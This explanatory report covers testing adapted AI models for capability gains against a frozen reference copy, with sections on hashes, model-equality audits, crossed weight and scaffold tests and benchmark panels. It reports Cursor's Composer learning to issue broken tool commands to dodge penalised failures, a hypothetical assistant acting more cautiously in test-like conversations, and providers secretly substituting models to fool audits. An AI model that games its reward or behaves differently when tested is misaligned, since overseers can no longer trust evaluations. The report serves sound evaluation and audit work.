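# Testing adapted AI models for capability gains against a frozen reference copy

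## Why an adapted model must be tested again

Reference testing checks whether an AI system has become more capable since its approval. A tester keeps an unchanged copy of the approved system, gives the same tasks to the copy and to the system now in use, and compares the scores. If the system in use does better by more than a set amount, the tester treats the gain as a breach of the approval. The method is useful only if systems change after release, and most evaluations are designed as if they don't.

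### From training to release

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a network of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit acts on another. The weights start out random, and training changes them little by little until the model produces useful outputs. A snapshot of the weights therefore captures what the model knows, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. After this training, developers adjust the weights further, often using ratings from people, to make the model behave appropriately. The weights then stay fixed, even when a user praises the model in a chat.

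The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and points out that the freezing is easy to overlook although the rest depends on it. Evaluators from the company or a government institute test the frozen model with tasks and hostile questioning to find out, for example, whether it can write malware or give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Their report also describes what users get, because the company ships the same model they tested. To improve the model, the company gathers feedback, trains a new version away from the public, evaluates it again and releases it.

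An approval covers the scaffold around a model as well as the model's weights. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a model coupled with a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, memory, tools and control logic that let the model act over many steps. A change to either part can make the agent better at its work. The certified model is therefore the version that evaluators tested and approved, together with the scaffold in which they tested it.

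### Three levels of change after release

Continual learning is a change in a system's behaviour caused by experience after release. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of it by where the change occurs.

In-context learning lasts only for a session. The model works from the whole conversation so far, so a correction in the second message can shape the tenth reply, as in any long ChatGPT conversation. Wilf-Townsend (2025) mentions in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that Claude, Anthropic's model, also writes summaries for itself in long sessions to preserve some of the earlier content.

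Storage-based learning adds an external store that the system can write to and read in later sessions, while the weights stay fixed. The store may hold notes about a user, or skills, which are written procedures that an agent loads when a task needs them. Meta's Muse Wonder models have a feature called "active memory", which Meta describes in Engadget's *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier* as an ability to carry what matters across conversations and bring back the relevant details. That description fits a store of this kind, but it doesn't cover how the feature works.

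Parameter-based learning changes a model's weights. The clearest deployed example is the Tab model in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025). It is trained with reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens behaviour that earns reward, and here the reward comes from users. For example, if Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%, it can score an accepted suggestion at 0.75, a rejected one at −0.25 and silence at 0. A suggestion with acceptance chance *p* then earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive exactly when *p* exceeds 0.25. Cursor's actual formula is more complicated. Rolling out a new version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

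Cursor has since applied a similar method to Composer, its model for carrying out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that the company could ship a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from use of the current version, turns them into reward signals and adjusts all the model's weights. Before release, it evaluates the new version for significant regressions. A regulator worried about forbidden capability gains would instead check whether the model had improved, and at what.

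The same account shows that such training can have effects nobody intended. At first Cursor discarded training examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. The model then learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures never counted against it. Later, Cursor noticed through monitoring that the model had begun to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Neither change was a dangerous capability, but both arose from ordinary use.

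A capability test should cover an agent's stored memory as well as its weights, because an agent with a large library of skills may do things that the same weights could not do on the day of approval. Writers disagree about whether stored memory counts as adaptation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves the term continual learning for changes in weights, because a harmful document can be deleted, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. Ren and colleagues likewise call scaffold changes faster and easier to reverse. That is a good reason to treat memory and weights differently when something has gone wrong, but not to leave memory out of the test.

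Memory across sessions is a selling point of the most advanced models, but there is no evidence that their weights change through use. In December 2025 Wilf-Townsend wrote that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model able to update itself through everyday use. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists that month's flagships as separate named versions, each with its own identifier: Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th and Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th. A fixed name is weak evidence of fixed weights, since providers disclose little about how often they update a model. Still, the most advanced models seem to rely on memory, while more specialised products such as Cursor's seem to be retrained on live use. Even with those products, the company does the training, on pooled data, and deploys one new version at a time.

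Commercial pressure favours more adaptation. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, estimates that 30 to 50% of a lab's computing power goes to serving users and does almost nothing to improve the model. He calls this a waste, because only deployment reveals what users need and where the model fails. But predictability is also valuable. Gabe Goodhart, an IBM architect quoted in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, says that "modern AI relies on static weights to build trust" and that a continuously learning model could behave differently for different users.

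### How an evaluation expires

The Oxford piece describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, which passes its pre-release tests because it refuses to write malware and shows only limited skill at exploiting known vulnerabilities. It then learns from its users for six months. Some are security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons, and CodeBot learns the techniques from them. Others object when it refuses a request, usually with an honest explanation, and training for user satisfaction makes it more likely to comply. It may also become more cautious in conversations that resemble a test. Although no one attacked CodeBot or decided to make it more capable, the pre-release report no longer describes the current system.

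This thought experiment does not show how quickly an evaluation becomes outdated. It is useful because it separates changes in what a system can do from changes in what it is inclined to do, and a capability test directly addresses only the first. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that a gain in one capability can improve others that seem unrelated, while specialisation can make the system lose skills elsewhere. A tester who checks only the field in which a system has been learning could miss the gain that matters, and a single overall average could hide a gain that is offset by a loss.

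Some laws, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, apply certain provisions only to models trained with more than a given amount of computing power, which serves as a rough proxy for capability. Wilf-Townsend argues that this proxy becomes less reliable once models gain abilities through use. If each user's copy develops separately, there will be at least as many models as users. An audit before sale would then provide little information about what a copy can do after a year of use in a pharmaceutical laboratory.

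Liability also becomes harder to assign. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes care that its model does not discriminate by race, a software firm retrains the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's daily use unintentionally makes it discriminate. The agent caused the harm but understands the system least. Rules aimed at companies instead of models have the same problem, because they also focus on what happens before release. Wilf-Townsend cautions that continual learning may never arrive, or may amount to little more than better memory.

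Companies still hold models back at the point of release. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Such a pause acts at release, but continual learning moves part of the risk to the months afterwards.

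The Oxford piece proposes drift bounds, among other remedies. A deployed model would have to stay within some measurable distance of its evaluated state, and straying too far would automatically trigger a new evaluation. The piece acknowledges that none of its remedies is fully developed. Reference testing is one way to measure the distance from the evaluated state, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already gives a limited role to comparisons between models.

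### Bans that need a line

Such a number is most needed where people want to ban self-improving or superhuman AI outright. *A Narrow Path*, a plan meant to deal with the risk of human extinction from AI for at least 20 years, rests on four conditions, as listed by starship006 (2024), a critic of the plan: no AIs improving AIs, no AIs capable of breaking out of their environment, no unbounded AIs, and a limit on general intelligence that keeps systems below superhuman level at general tasks. Read literally, the first condition forbids even an assistant that writes itself a note on how to do better next time.

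In an online exchange about the plan, one objector argued that this condition would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. *A Narrow Path* replied that it had narrowed the condition to "found systems", meaning systems produced by mathematical optimisation rather than code written by people. This exempts ordinary software but doesn't distinguish between language models, since optimisation produces them all. The condition therefore can't separate a model that has learned a team's coding conventions from one that has learned to break into networks.

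Other proposals base the limit on the kind of system being built. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Article I of a related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, would bar each party from developing or deploying it, or trying to. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* opposes building systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy until someone can guarantee that they are secure. A bill in the US Congress from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposes up to 20 years in prison for developers who violate a ban on superintelligence, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*.

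None of these prohibitions, as worded, includes a test against a reference copy. Each specifies a condition or an end state, so an inspector would need some other measure to decide whether last month's updates were routine.

Cursor changes Composer's weights every few hours, whatever Composer wants, so testing for the resulting capability gain requires no theory of motive. The legal scholar Peter Salib's doubts about the attention given to self-improvement concern what an AI would want. The standard argument holds that an AI able to improve itself would do so, because greater capability helps with almost any goal, and that repeated rounds would produce a system beyond control. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) thinks this is less likely than people assume, and warns that a fixation on insignificant dangers could inhibit innovation and draw attention away from significant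 ones. His concern about innovation also applies to testing adapted models, and is a reason to tolerate some gain before calling a breach.

### The test in five steps

In this report, the reference copy is the stored, unchanging copy of the certified model, and the adapted system is the deployed version after it has changed.

1. **Store the copy.** At approval, the tester saves the weights, the scaffold, the settings and whatever else it takes to run the system as evaluators ran it. Commercial tools often work the other way. In Microsoft's Foundry, a platform for building AI agents, each improvement becomes the next baseline, as Dotson (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*, reports. That suits a team that wants steady progress, but a baseline that rises with the system hides the total distance travelled.
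2. **Pick the tasks.** They should call on the capabilities that the approval was worried about, and they should be held-out tasks, which neither the model nor its adaptation process has seen.
3. **Run both systems.** Each attempts the same tasks with the same time, budget and number of tries. The adapted system keeps what it has accumulated, because a system that has changed only through its memory turns back into the reference copy once the tester empties the memory. Learning stops for the duration. Otherwise the test becomes training material, and the system may learn to pass it.
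4. **Estimate the gain.** The tester subtracts one score from the other and works out how much of the difference could be chance.
5. **Compare the gain with the margin.** The margin is the gain that the rule tolerates. A gain that exceeds it is a breach, with consequences fixed in advance.

The quantity in the fourth step is the capability delta. For an adapted system *A* at time *t* and a reference copy *R*:

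Δ(*t*) = *S*(*A* at *t*; *T*, *C*) − *S*(*R*; *T*, *C*)

Here *S* is the score, *T* the set of tasks and *C* the conditions of the test. *T* and *C* are the same in both terms, so the tester has to run the reference copy afresh whenever the tasks or the conditions change and cannot simply look up its old score. With invented figures, purely as arithmetic:

- The reference copy solves 84 of 200 tasks, a score of 42%.
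- The adapted system solves 104 of the same 200 tasks, a score of 52%.
- The capability delta is 52 − 42 = 10 percentage points, which exceeds a margin of 5.

A delta measures an adapted model's gain at one date. Pacchiardi and colleagues would focus instead on how a learning system changes over time. Before release, evaluators would expose it to long stretches of controlled experience, suspend learning at intervals to measure it, and use the results to forecast how deployed copies will change. They grant that forecasts may fail if small differences in experience lead to widely different behaviour. A delta test avoids that difficulty because it measures the existing system, but it finds a gain only after the gain has happened. Since nobody can test a general-purpose system after every update, some time will pass before anyone tests for the gain.

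## The reference copy and how a gain is traced to its cause

Months can pass between an approval and a test, and the tester then has to restore the certified model exactly. The reference copy therefore has to include everything that could affect a score, not just the weights. The same weights can give different answers with a different prompt, a newer version of a tool or different serving software.

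### What the copy contains

| Part | What it does | How a change could alter the score |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned in training | Providers often round weights to fewer bits to save money (quantisation), which can change answers |
| Tokenizer | Cuts text into the tokens that the model reads | A different cut gives the model a different input |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before the user's message | New instructions can make the model more persistent or more likely to refuse |
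| Scaffold | Runs the loop in which the model acts and sets its limits | More retries, or better handling of long sessions, let the same model finish more tasks |
| Tool versions | Supply the browser, compiler, search engine and code libraries | An old command may fail, or a newer tool may do more of the work |
| Memory state | Holds the notes, files and skills that the system could read at approval | Notes added later may contain solutions; even an empty store is worth recording as the starting point |
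| Sampling settings | Control how much chance enters the choice of each token | More randomness can make answers more varied and less reliable |
| Serving software | Runs the model on the hardware | Bugs and shortcuts can degrade answers without anyone touching the model |

Failures in the less obvious parts of a system have already happened. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates caused a modified system prompt to reach users of Grok, the chatbot on X. In the same year, bugs in Anthropic's serving infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anyone who tested either system while it was faulty would have measured the effects of the fault along with those of the model.

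Sampling settings also differ between honest providers. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from TokenRhythm Technologies, providers choose temperatures, cut-offs, penalties for repeated words and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. A tester who stores only the settings customers can see may therefore miss some that affected the approved scores.

### Hashes for files, proofs for answers

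A cryptographic hash shows whether stored files have changed. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files that give the same string under a sound modern function. Flipping a single bit in a huge file of weights produces a different string. At approval, the tester computes a hash for every file in the copy, lists the hashes, and deposits a hash of the list with the regulator. Anyone with access to the files can later repeat the calculation and compare the result with the deposited hash. The regulator never has to hold the weights, which a company will want to keep secret.

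The tester should also hash the adapted system's weights and memory before and after each test. If the hashes differ, the system kept learning during the test.

Converting the weights to a new file format for different hardware changes every hash, even if the model's behaviour stays the same. Hashes also don't show which model produced an answer, so a company can show the inspector a file with the right hash and run the test on another model.

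Cryptographic proofs of inference would close the second gap. In *Sable* (2026), the company attaches a proof to each output, and a verifier checks that a model with particular weights produced exactly that output. Before doing any heavy calculation, the verifier compares the proof with a commitment to the weights, a fixed value that works much like a hash, so it immediately rejects a proof made with other weights. Earlier methods of this kind were held back by the amount of computation they needed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) cited a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by MobileNet, a compact image-recognition network, and concluded that such methods scaled too poorly for large language models.

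### Tests for a served model

A tester who can only send prompts and read replies has nothing to hash. Gao and colleagues treat the problem as a statistical one: do the replies come from the same distribution as replies from the reference weights? The tester sends the same prompts to both and counts, for each pair of replies to a prompt, the positions at which the two have the same token. The distance between the sources is

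distance = *a* + *b* − 2*c*

where *a* is the average similarity of two replies from the reference weights, *b* the average similarity of two replies from the service, and *c* the average similarity of one reply from each. If both sources are the same model, the three averages agree apart from chance and the distance is close to zero. To find out how large a distance chance can produce, the tester shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and recalculates it.

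With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, this test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical distortion in about three out of four trials. The distortions were quantisation and watermarking, and the test was much weaker at detecting a switch to 16-bit weights. When Gao and colleagues trained a small Llama model further, with a single pass through 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time. This held even when the training examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

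An audit of 31 commercial services that sold access to four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 found that 11 gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each service cost less than a dollar to audit. Some services' replies differed more from those of the published weights than an entirely different model's would have. But the size of this difference explained only about 39% of the variation across services in how much their scores on a coding benchmark differed, since two models can fail the same task in different ways. Comparing replies can therefore confirm that a reference copy is intact, but it cannot measure an adapted system's gain.

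Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to three resellers of well-known models, warns that a pass does not guarantee that a reseller serves the model faithfully, because the test covers only the prompts the tester sent. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) found that, for two of three models, three methods all failed to reliably detect that a provider had rounded the model to 8 bits.

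Later methods are cheaper or more sensitive, but each works only under certain conditions. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost tied. At the lowest temperature a model nearly always opens its reply to a given prompt with the same token, but on a tied prompt a tiny change in the weights can change which one comes first. Such prompts are easy to find by sending many random ones three times each and keeping those that don't always get the same answer. They report detection as good as that of methods with deeper access, at about a thirtieth of the cost of the next best method that sees only text. *DiFR* (2025) suits a tester who has the weights. The tester replays the service's output with the same random seed and checks each token. In this way, 300 tokens were enough to identify a model rounded to 4 bits almost without error.

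A provider that substitutes a different model for only some requests is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* considers one that does this for a tenth of requests. With the alarm threshold set high enough to tolerate honest differences in settings, the test by Gao and colleagues and the rank-based test never caught the substitution in 200 requests. *API-TAIL*'s own method caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, but never in one set-up, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model family. The company that developed the method ran the comparison itself, using its own adaptations of the rival tests, so the ranking needs independent confirmation.

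Reference testing gives a company a particular reason to cheat in this way. A company that wants to hide a gain benefits if the reference copy looks better than it is, and could make it look better by letting the newer model answer some of the prompts. The simplest protection is for the tester to run the copy on the tester's own machines. If the company insists on hosting it, proofs or replay protect better than measuring a distance between distributions.

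### Why old scores are not enough

The reference copy needs to be rerun whenever a later version is tested, because the test itself changes. Running it only once, at approval, would cost less, but later versions would then be compared with a score from a different test. An agent that books travel or searches for vulnerabilities depends on websites and software that other people update. Many open-ended tasks have no answer key, so another model grades them, and its provider may replace it.

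Suppose the reference copy scored 42% at approval. A year later, some of the websites used in the test have become harder to navigate. The adapted system scores 45%, an apparent gain of 3 points, which is within the allowed margin of 5. But the reference copy, run again on the same day, scores 36%, so the actual gain is 9 points. If the test had become easier instead, an unchanged system could appear to exceed the margin.

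An unchanged system can score differently each time it takes the same test. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, tested simulated trading agents twice on the same held-out task, with other tasks in between. One agent kept nothing from task to task, so it could not learn or forget, yet its score fell between the two tests in 23.6% of cases. This is why Lin and colleagues subtract the unchanged agent's result at the same point in the sequence rather than its starting score.

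Saved transcripts can solve part of the problem. If only the grader has changed, the tester can regrade the reference copy's old answers alongside the new ones. If a website has been redesigned, the tester has to run the copy again, because the transcripts can't show how it would have performed on the new site.

If an online tool has changed its command format by the time the reference copy is re-run, the old scaffold may fail on tasks the approved system could once do. The reference score then drops, and the delta grows for reasons unrelated to the adapted system. The tester can avoid this by running both systems against a saved snapshot of the old tools and websites, but the test will then miss anything the adapted system has learned about the new ones. If the test needs live tools and websites, the tester may have to repair the copy's connection to a tool, and should record the repair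 and change nothing else.

### Crossing old and new parts

The capability delta measures the size of a gain but doesn't identify its cause. The right remedy depends on the cause, since changes to notes are easier to undo than changes to weights. A tester can separate the contributions of the weights and the scaffold by testing them in different combinations.

Write *S*₀₀ for the score of the approved weights with the approved scaffold and memory. The first digit stands for the weights and the second for the scaffold together with the memory; 0 means the approved version and 1 the current one. *S*₁₁ is then the adapted system as users meet it, and *S*₁₀ and *S*₀₁ are mixtures that the tester assembles for the purpose. The effects are:

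- weight effect: *W* = *S*₁₀ − *S*₀₀
- scaffold effect: *H* = *S*₀₁ − *S*₀₀
- interaction: *I* = *S*₁₁ − *S*₁₀ − *S*₀₁ + *S*₀₀

The three sum to *S*₁₁ − *S*₀₀, the capability delta. The interaction is the part of the gain that appears only when the new weights and the new scaffold are used together.

Here is the earlier example of 200 tasks with the two missing scores filled in. All the figures are invented, as arithmetic.

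| | Approved scaffold and memory | Current scaffold and memory |
|---|---|---|
| Approved weights | 84 tasks (42%) | 94 tasks (47%) |
| Current weights | 86 tasks (43%) | 104 tasks (52%) |

The weight effect is 43 − 42 = 1 point and the scaffold effect is 47 − 42 = 5 points. The interaction is 52 − 43 − 47 + 42 = 4 points, perhaps because the retrained model has become better at using its notes. These add up to the delta of 10. If the margin is 5, the new weights and the new scaffold each pass when tested alone, since neither gain exceeds the margin, but their combined gain does. The margin should therefore apply to the complete system, with the other scores used to look for the cause.

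A common shortcut is to empty the adapted system's memory, restore the old scaffold and attribute the drop in score to memory and scaffold. In the example the drop is 52 − 43 = 9 points, which is *H* + *I*. This is how much the company would remove by wiping the store today. The scaffold effect measured on the old weights is 5 points, which is how much the same notes and tools would have added to the approved model's score. Both figures are correct. A tester who needs one number for each cause can split the interaction equally, which here gives 3 points to the weights and 7 to the scaffold.

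If a company trained the new weights inside the new scaffold, the model may use the old scaffold's tools poorly, and a low *S*₁₀ would then partly reflect a pairing that nobody will deploy. The interaction is also less certain than the delta because it includes chance variation from four scores instead of two. Treating memory and scaffold as separate factors would be more informative, but it takes eight combinations.

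### How a comparison of weights can miss everything

When a system improves only through its scaffold, the weight effect is zero by definition. The best-known case is the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, a coding agent that rewrites its own code while its underlying language model stays frozen. Its score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems from GitHub, rose from 20% to 50%. Comparing the model's weights before and after would have missed this gain because they were identical.

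A scaffold can also change a score without any learning. Suppose the same model scores 60% with a plain scaffold and 95% with one that better manages what the model keeps in view. A tester who ran the reference copy with the plain scaffold and the adapted system with the better one would report a large breach even if the model had learned nothing. With the scaffolds swapped, the tester could miss a large gain.

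Lin and colleagues had a large model, Qwen3.8-Max, write skills for the trading tasks and gave them to three smaller models whose weights stayed fixed. The value of the skills depended heavily on which model used them. The best-performing set raised the score of Qwen3.8-27B by 1.96, but those of the two smallest models by only 0.27 and 0.03. Fine-tuning the models' weights on the large model's work instead raised the score of Qwen3.8-27B by 2.19. An inspector who checked only the weights would have seen a change after fine-tuning but none after the skills were added, although the two gains were almost equal. The skills came from SkillBoost, a method by the same team, and the test covered a single simulated domain, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

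### Measuring gains at fixed weights

Four research protocols from 2026 measure what agents gain from notes, tools and experience while their weights stay fixed. They cover the top row of the crossed table. They show how large the gains can be, how often no gain appears, and what a tester has to control for.

*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) measures gains from experience in board games and in NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game. An agent plays a round of training games, reviews them, and may then rewrite its inventory of Python programs, strategies and notes. The next round starts with an empty conversation and the new inventory, so the agent can carry over what it learned only through those files. At each checkpoint it also plays held-out games, whose moves and results are kept out of the review. The main chess condition has 16 training games, 12 held-out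 games at the same difficulty and 12 against a stronger opponent. The cycle repeats 20 times. The score is the percentage of available points, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

| Game | Model | Held-out score at the start | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Claude Fable 5 | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Chess | Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 66.4% |
| Chess | GPT-5.6 Sol | near 0% | 36.9% |
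| Go (5 × 5 board) | Claude Fable 5 | 20% | 80% |
| Go (5 × 5 board) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 10–25% |
| Hex (6 × 6 board) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40% | 77.5% |

One of the Claude Fable 5 agents improved by writing its own chess engine and revising it after particular defeats, for instance by adding a search for moves that escape check. By the end, most of its skill was in that program, which a test of the bare model would not have run. Gains against stronger opponents were generally smaller or less consistent. Several models stayed near their starting score or got worse, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did very well at chess and Hex, declined at NetHack.

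The protocol also measures plasticity, which is the rise in the held-out score divided by the amount spent on model calls for playing and reviewing. Up to the point where improvement levelled off, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 points per $1,000, Claude Opus 5 gained 233 and Claude Fable 5 gained only 57, although Fable reached the highest level. At Sol's average rate, a 5-point gain would cost roughly $17. An agent in heavy use could spend that within hours, but it is far from certain that its work would teach it as efficiently as these games did.

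For a regulator, the design has some gaps. With only twelve games, turning one loss into a win moves the score by 8.3 points. The starting score comes from the first checkpoint, so the unchanged agent is not re-run beside each later version. This matters less in chess than on the open web, because the rules and the opponent stay the same. Results can also depend on when the test is run. Claude Opus 5 had improved substantially at Go, but its score dropped sharply at the last checkpoint after it made an error in building a tool. A test at that point would have missed a capability that the agent could regain by repairing one file. Singh and colleagues add that they can't separate the value of experience from the value of extra computation, since an agent that spent the same money thinking, without any games to learn from, might also have improved. That distinction matters for understanding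 learning, but the gain would be part of the capability delta either way.

Lin and colleagues come closer to a reference test, because an unchanged agent goes through the same sequence as the learning one. Their benchmark, EvoPathBench, contains 1,800 sequences of simulated trading tasks, built from real market data and generated data with similar properties. Each sequence offers five chances to learn. Before the first and after each one, the benchmark freezes the agent's memory or skills and tests a read-only copy on held-out tasks, which gives six checkpoints. Two differences then measure the effect of learning:

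- capability evolution gain = average score of the learning agent − average score of an agent that does not learn
- state-use effect = average score of the learning agent − average score of the same agent with its memory or skills switched off

SkillOpt, one of ten methods compared, beat the non-learning agent by 0.763 on tasks close to its training but scored 0.273 below it when market information looked different or the opponents changed. Switching off its skills made almost no difference on held-out tasks (−0.032), so its gain on familiar tasks is hard to credit to them. SkillBoost gained 1.597 on familiar tasks and 0.537 on shifted ones, with a state-use effect of 1.238, which is much better evidence that its skills caused its gains. Testing only on near copies of the training tasks would have made both methods look like improvements.

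The same experiments show that gains can displace older abilities. After learning unrelated tasks, SkillOpt lost more performance on earlier ones than the unchanged agent did, and the loss was concentrated in a minority of sequences. No method reliably revised outdated rules after the market changed. The average change may therefore be small even when a few systems have changed a lot.

In *Artifact-to-Capability*, Ban, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask what has improved when a score rises. They ran three self-improvement methods on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in Gomoku, a game won by placing five stones in a row. For each method, they compared the evolved system with a control that had an empty memory, the first round of skills, or the initial program in place of the evolved material. Both faced the same 1,876 fixed board positions, and a rule program decided which moves were acceptable.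 Because the model chooses moves partly by chance, they ran the empty-memory version twice, and the two runs disagreed on 46.7% of the positions in the larger set. With stored memories, disagreement was between 59.8% and 78.2%, so only the excess over 46.7% is evidence that the memories changed anything.

The method that stored written reflections passed more positions than its control, up to 10.3% from 8.0%. Ban and colleagues split the pass rate into two factors:

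share of good moves = share of legal moves × share of good moves among the legal ones

With an empty memory this was 49.8% × 16.0% = 8.0%. With the memory that raised the score most, it was 83.5% × 12.3% = 10.3%. The system had learned to avoid placing stones on occupied squares, but its choices among legal moves had become slightly worse. Ban and colleagues conclude that no new capability had formed. A safety tester has reason not to fully agree, because an agent that has only stopped breaking the rules by mistake can still have become more useful to someone with bad intentions. But the split does identify what changed, and a tester could similarly separate tasks that fail because of a malformed command from tasks that fail because of a lack of skill.

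The run of the Darwin Gödel Machine shows the risk of relying on a system's own measure of progress. An early version did better than the initial program on the fixed positions and won 19 of 20 games against the strongest opponent. The next versions won 9 and then 0, yet the internal score that guided the machine's evolution ended far higher than it began. All three methods ran on one model and one game, and different runs might fail differently. Even so, a company that reported only the internal score would have described a steady gain while the system was losing games it used to win.

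*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent with a reset run, in which the same agent starts each problem afresh. Each task is a series of related problems in one environment, and the tasks cover six fields, including software engineering, disease forecasting and poker. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscurely named tables, and gets a higher reward for using fewer queries. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The gain on each problem is the agent's reward with its experience minus its reward in the reset run. Both rewards are for the same problem, so its difficulty cancels out.

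To compare fields, they divide the gain by the room left for improvement:

normalised gain = (reward with experience − reward after reset) ÷ (maximum reward − reward after reset)

Results are averaged over five runs per task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest normalised gain, 25.4%, when it kept its whole history in context. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2% in the same set-up. ACE, an elaborate and expensive memory system, reached only 8.6% with GPT-5.4. Stored experience often made results worse, because agents generalised wrongly or kept relying on outdated beliefs.

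A breach rule should not adopt this normalisation automatically, because it makes the same point gain look larger when the starting score is higher. A 15-point rise from 40 to 55 out of 100 is a normalised gain of 25%, while a 15-point rise from 80 to 95 is a normalised gain of 75%. The tasks also reward knowledge of one particular database or codebase, a routine kind of adaptation that an approval would normally allow. The reset run is the part of this protocol that carries over, and any tester can perform it on a system whose memory can be switched off.

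However, a tester who applied it to a retrained system would be measuring memory on the new weights, because none of the four protocols includes a system whose weights change as it learns. Asawa and colleagues hope others will add such systems to their benchmark.

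## Choosing the benchmarks

Games and simulated trading suit research on learning because they are easy to score, but a regulator worries about other skills. The choice of tasks determines which gains a capability delta can measure. The benchmark has to leave room for improvement, so the original system can't already solve every task. It also has to test skills that the adaptation was not meant to change. Some of its tasks have to be close to the risks that led the regulator to set a limit, such as attacks on computer systems, biological weapons, automated AI research or long periods of unsupervised work. No single benchmark does all of this, so a tester needs several.

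### A panel of three groups

For an assistant approved for ordinary programming, the panel might look like this.

| Group | Example tasks | What a gain would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Approved use | Fixing bugs, adding features | Usually routine, since this is what the adaptation was for |
| General tasks outside it | Science questions, mathematics, office work | The learning has spread beyond its field, so the tester should look more widely |
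| Dangerous capabilities | Exploiting software flaws, planning work with pathogens, running AI experiments, working for hours unaided | The system has moved towards what the limit exists to prevent, whether or not anyone intended it |

General scores are a poor guide to dangerous capabilities. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Vanschoren (2025) warns that a model may score below the most advanced ones on general tests and still help with a cyberattack. A reasoning benchmark might not reveal a grasp of dangerous biology that a targeted test would. To save money, Vanschoren proposes running the expensive safety tests only on models that pass a capability threshold or will be used in high-risk fields. An adapted system that had improved only at writing exploits might then never be given those tests, so every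 comparison with the reference copy should include a short set of dangerous-capability tasks.

Many safety benchmarks measure something other than capability. AILuminate, one of the frameworks Vanschoren describes, assesses how well a system resists prompts meant to draw out dangerous or illegal behaviour. The eight benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) cover harmful compliance, excessive refusal, contextual harm and truthfulness. A system that had only become more willing to answer would score differently on such tests without having learned anything. To measure a change in capability, the tester needs tasks that a system can fail for lack of skill, such as turning a known vulnerability into a working exploit.

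The groups also need separate scores, because an average can hide large differences between them. The launch figures in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* illustrate this if its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, stands in for the reference copy, although Astra is a new model and not an adapted version of Sol.

| Group | Benchmark | Sol | Astra | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved use | DeepSWE (coding) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 1.4 |
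| Approved use | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 37.3% | 57.9% | 20.6 |
| General | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a blend of tests) | 60.9 | 61.2 | 0.3 |
| General | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.6% | 96.0% | 1.4 |
| Dangerous | ExploitBench (turning known flaws into attacks) | 78.5% | 100% | 21.5 |
| Dangerous | ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% | 33.5 |

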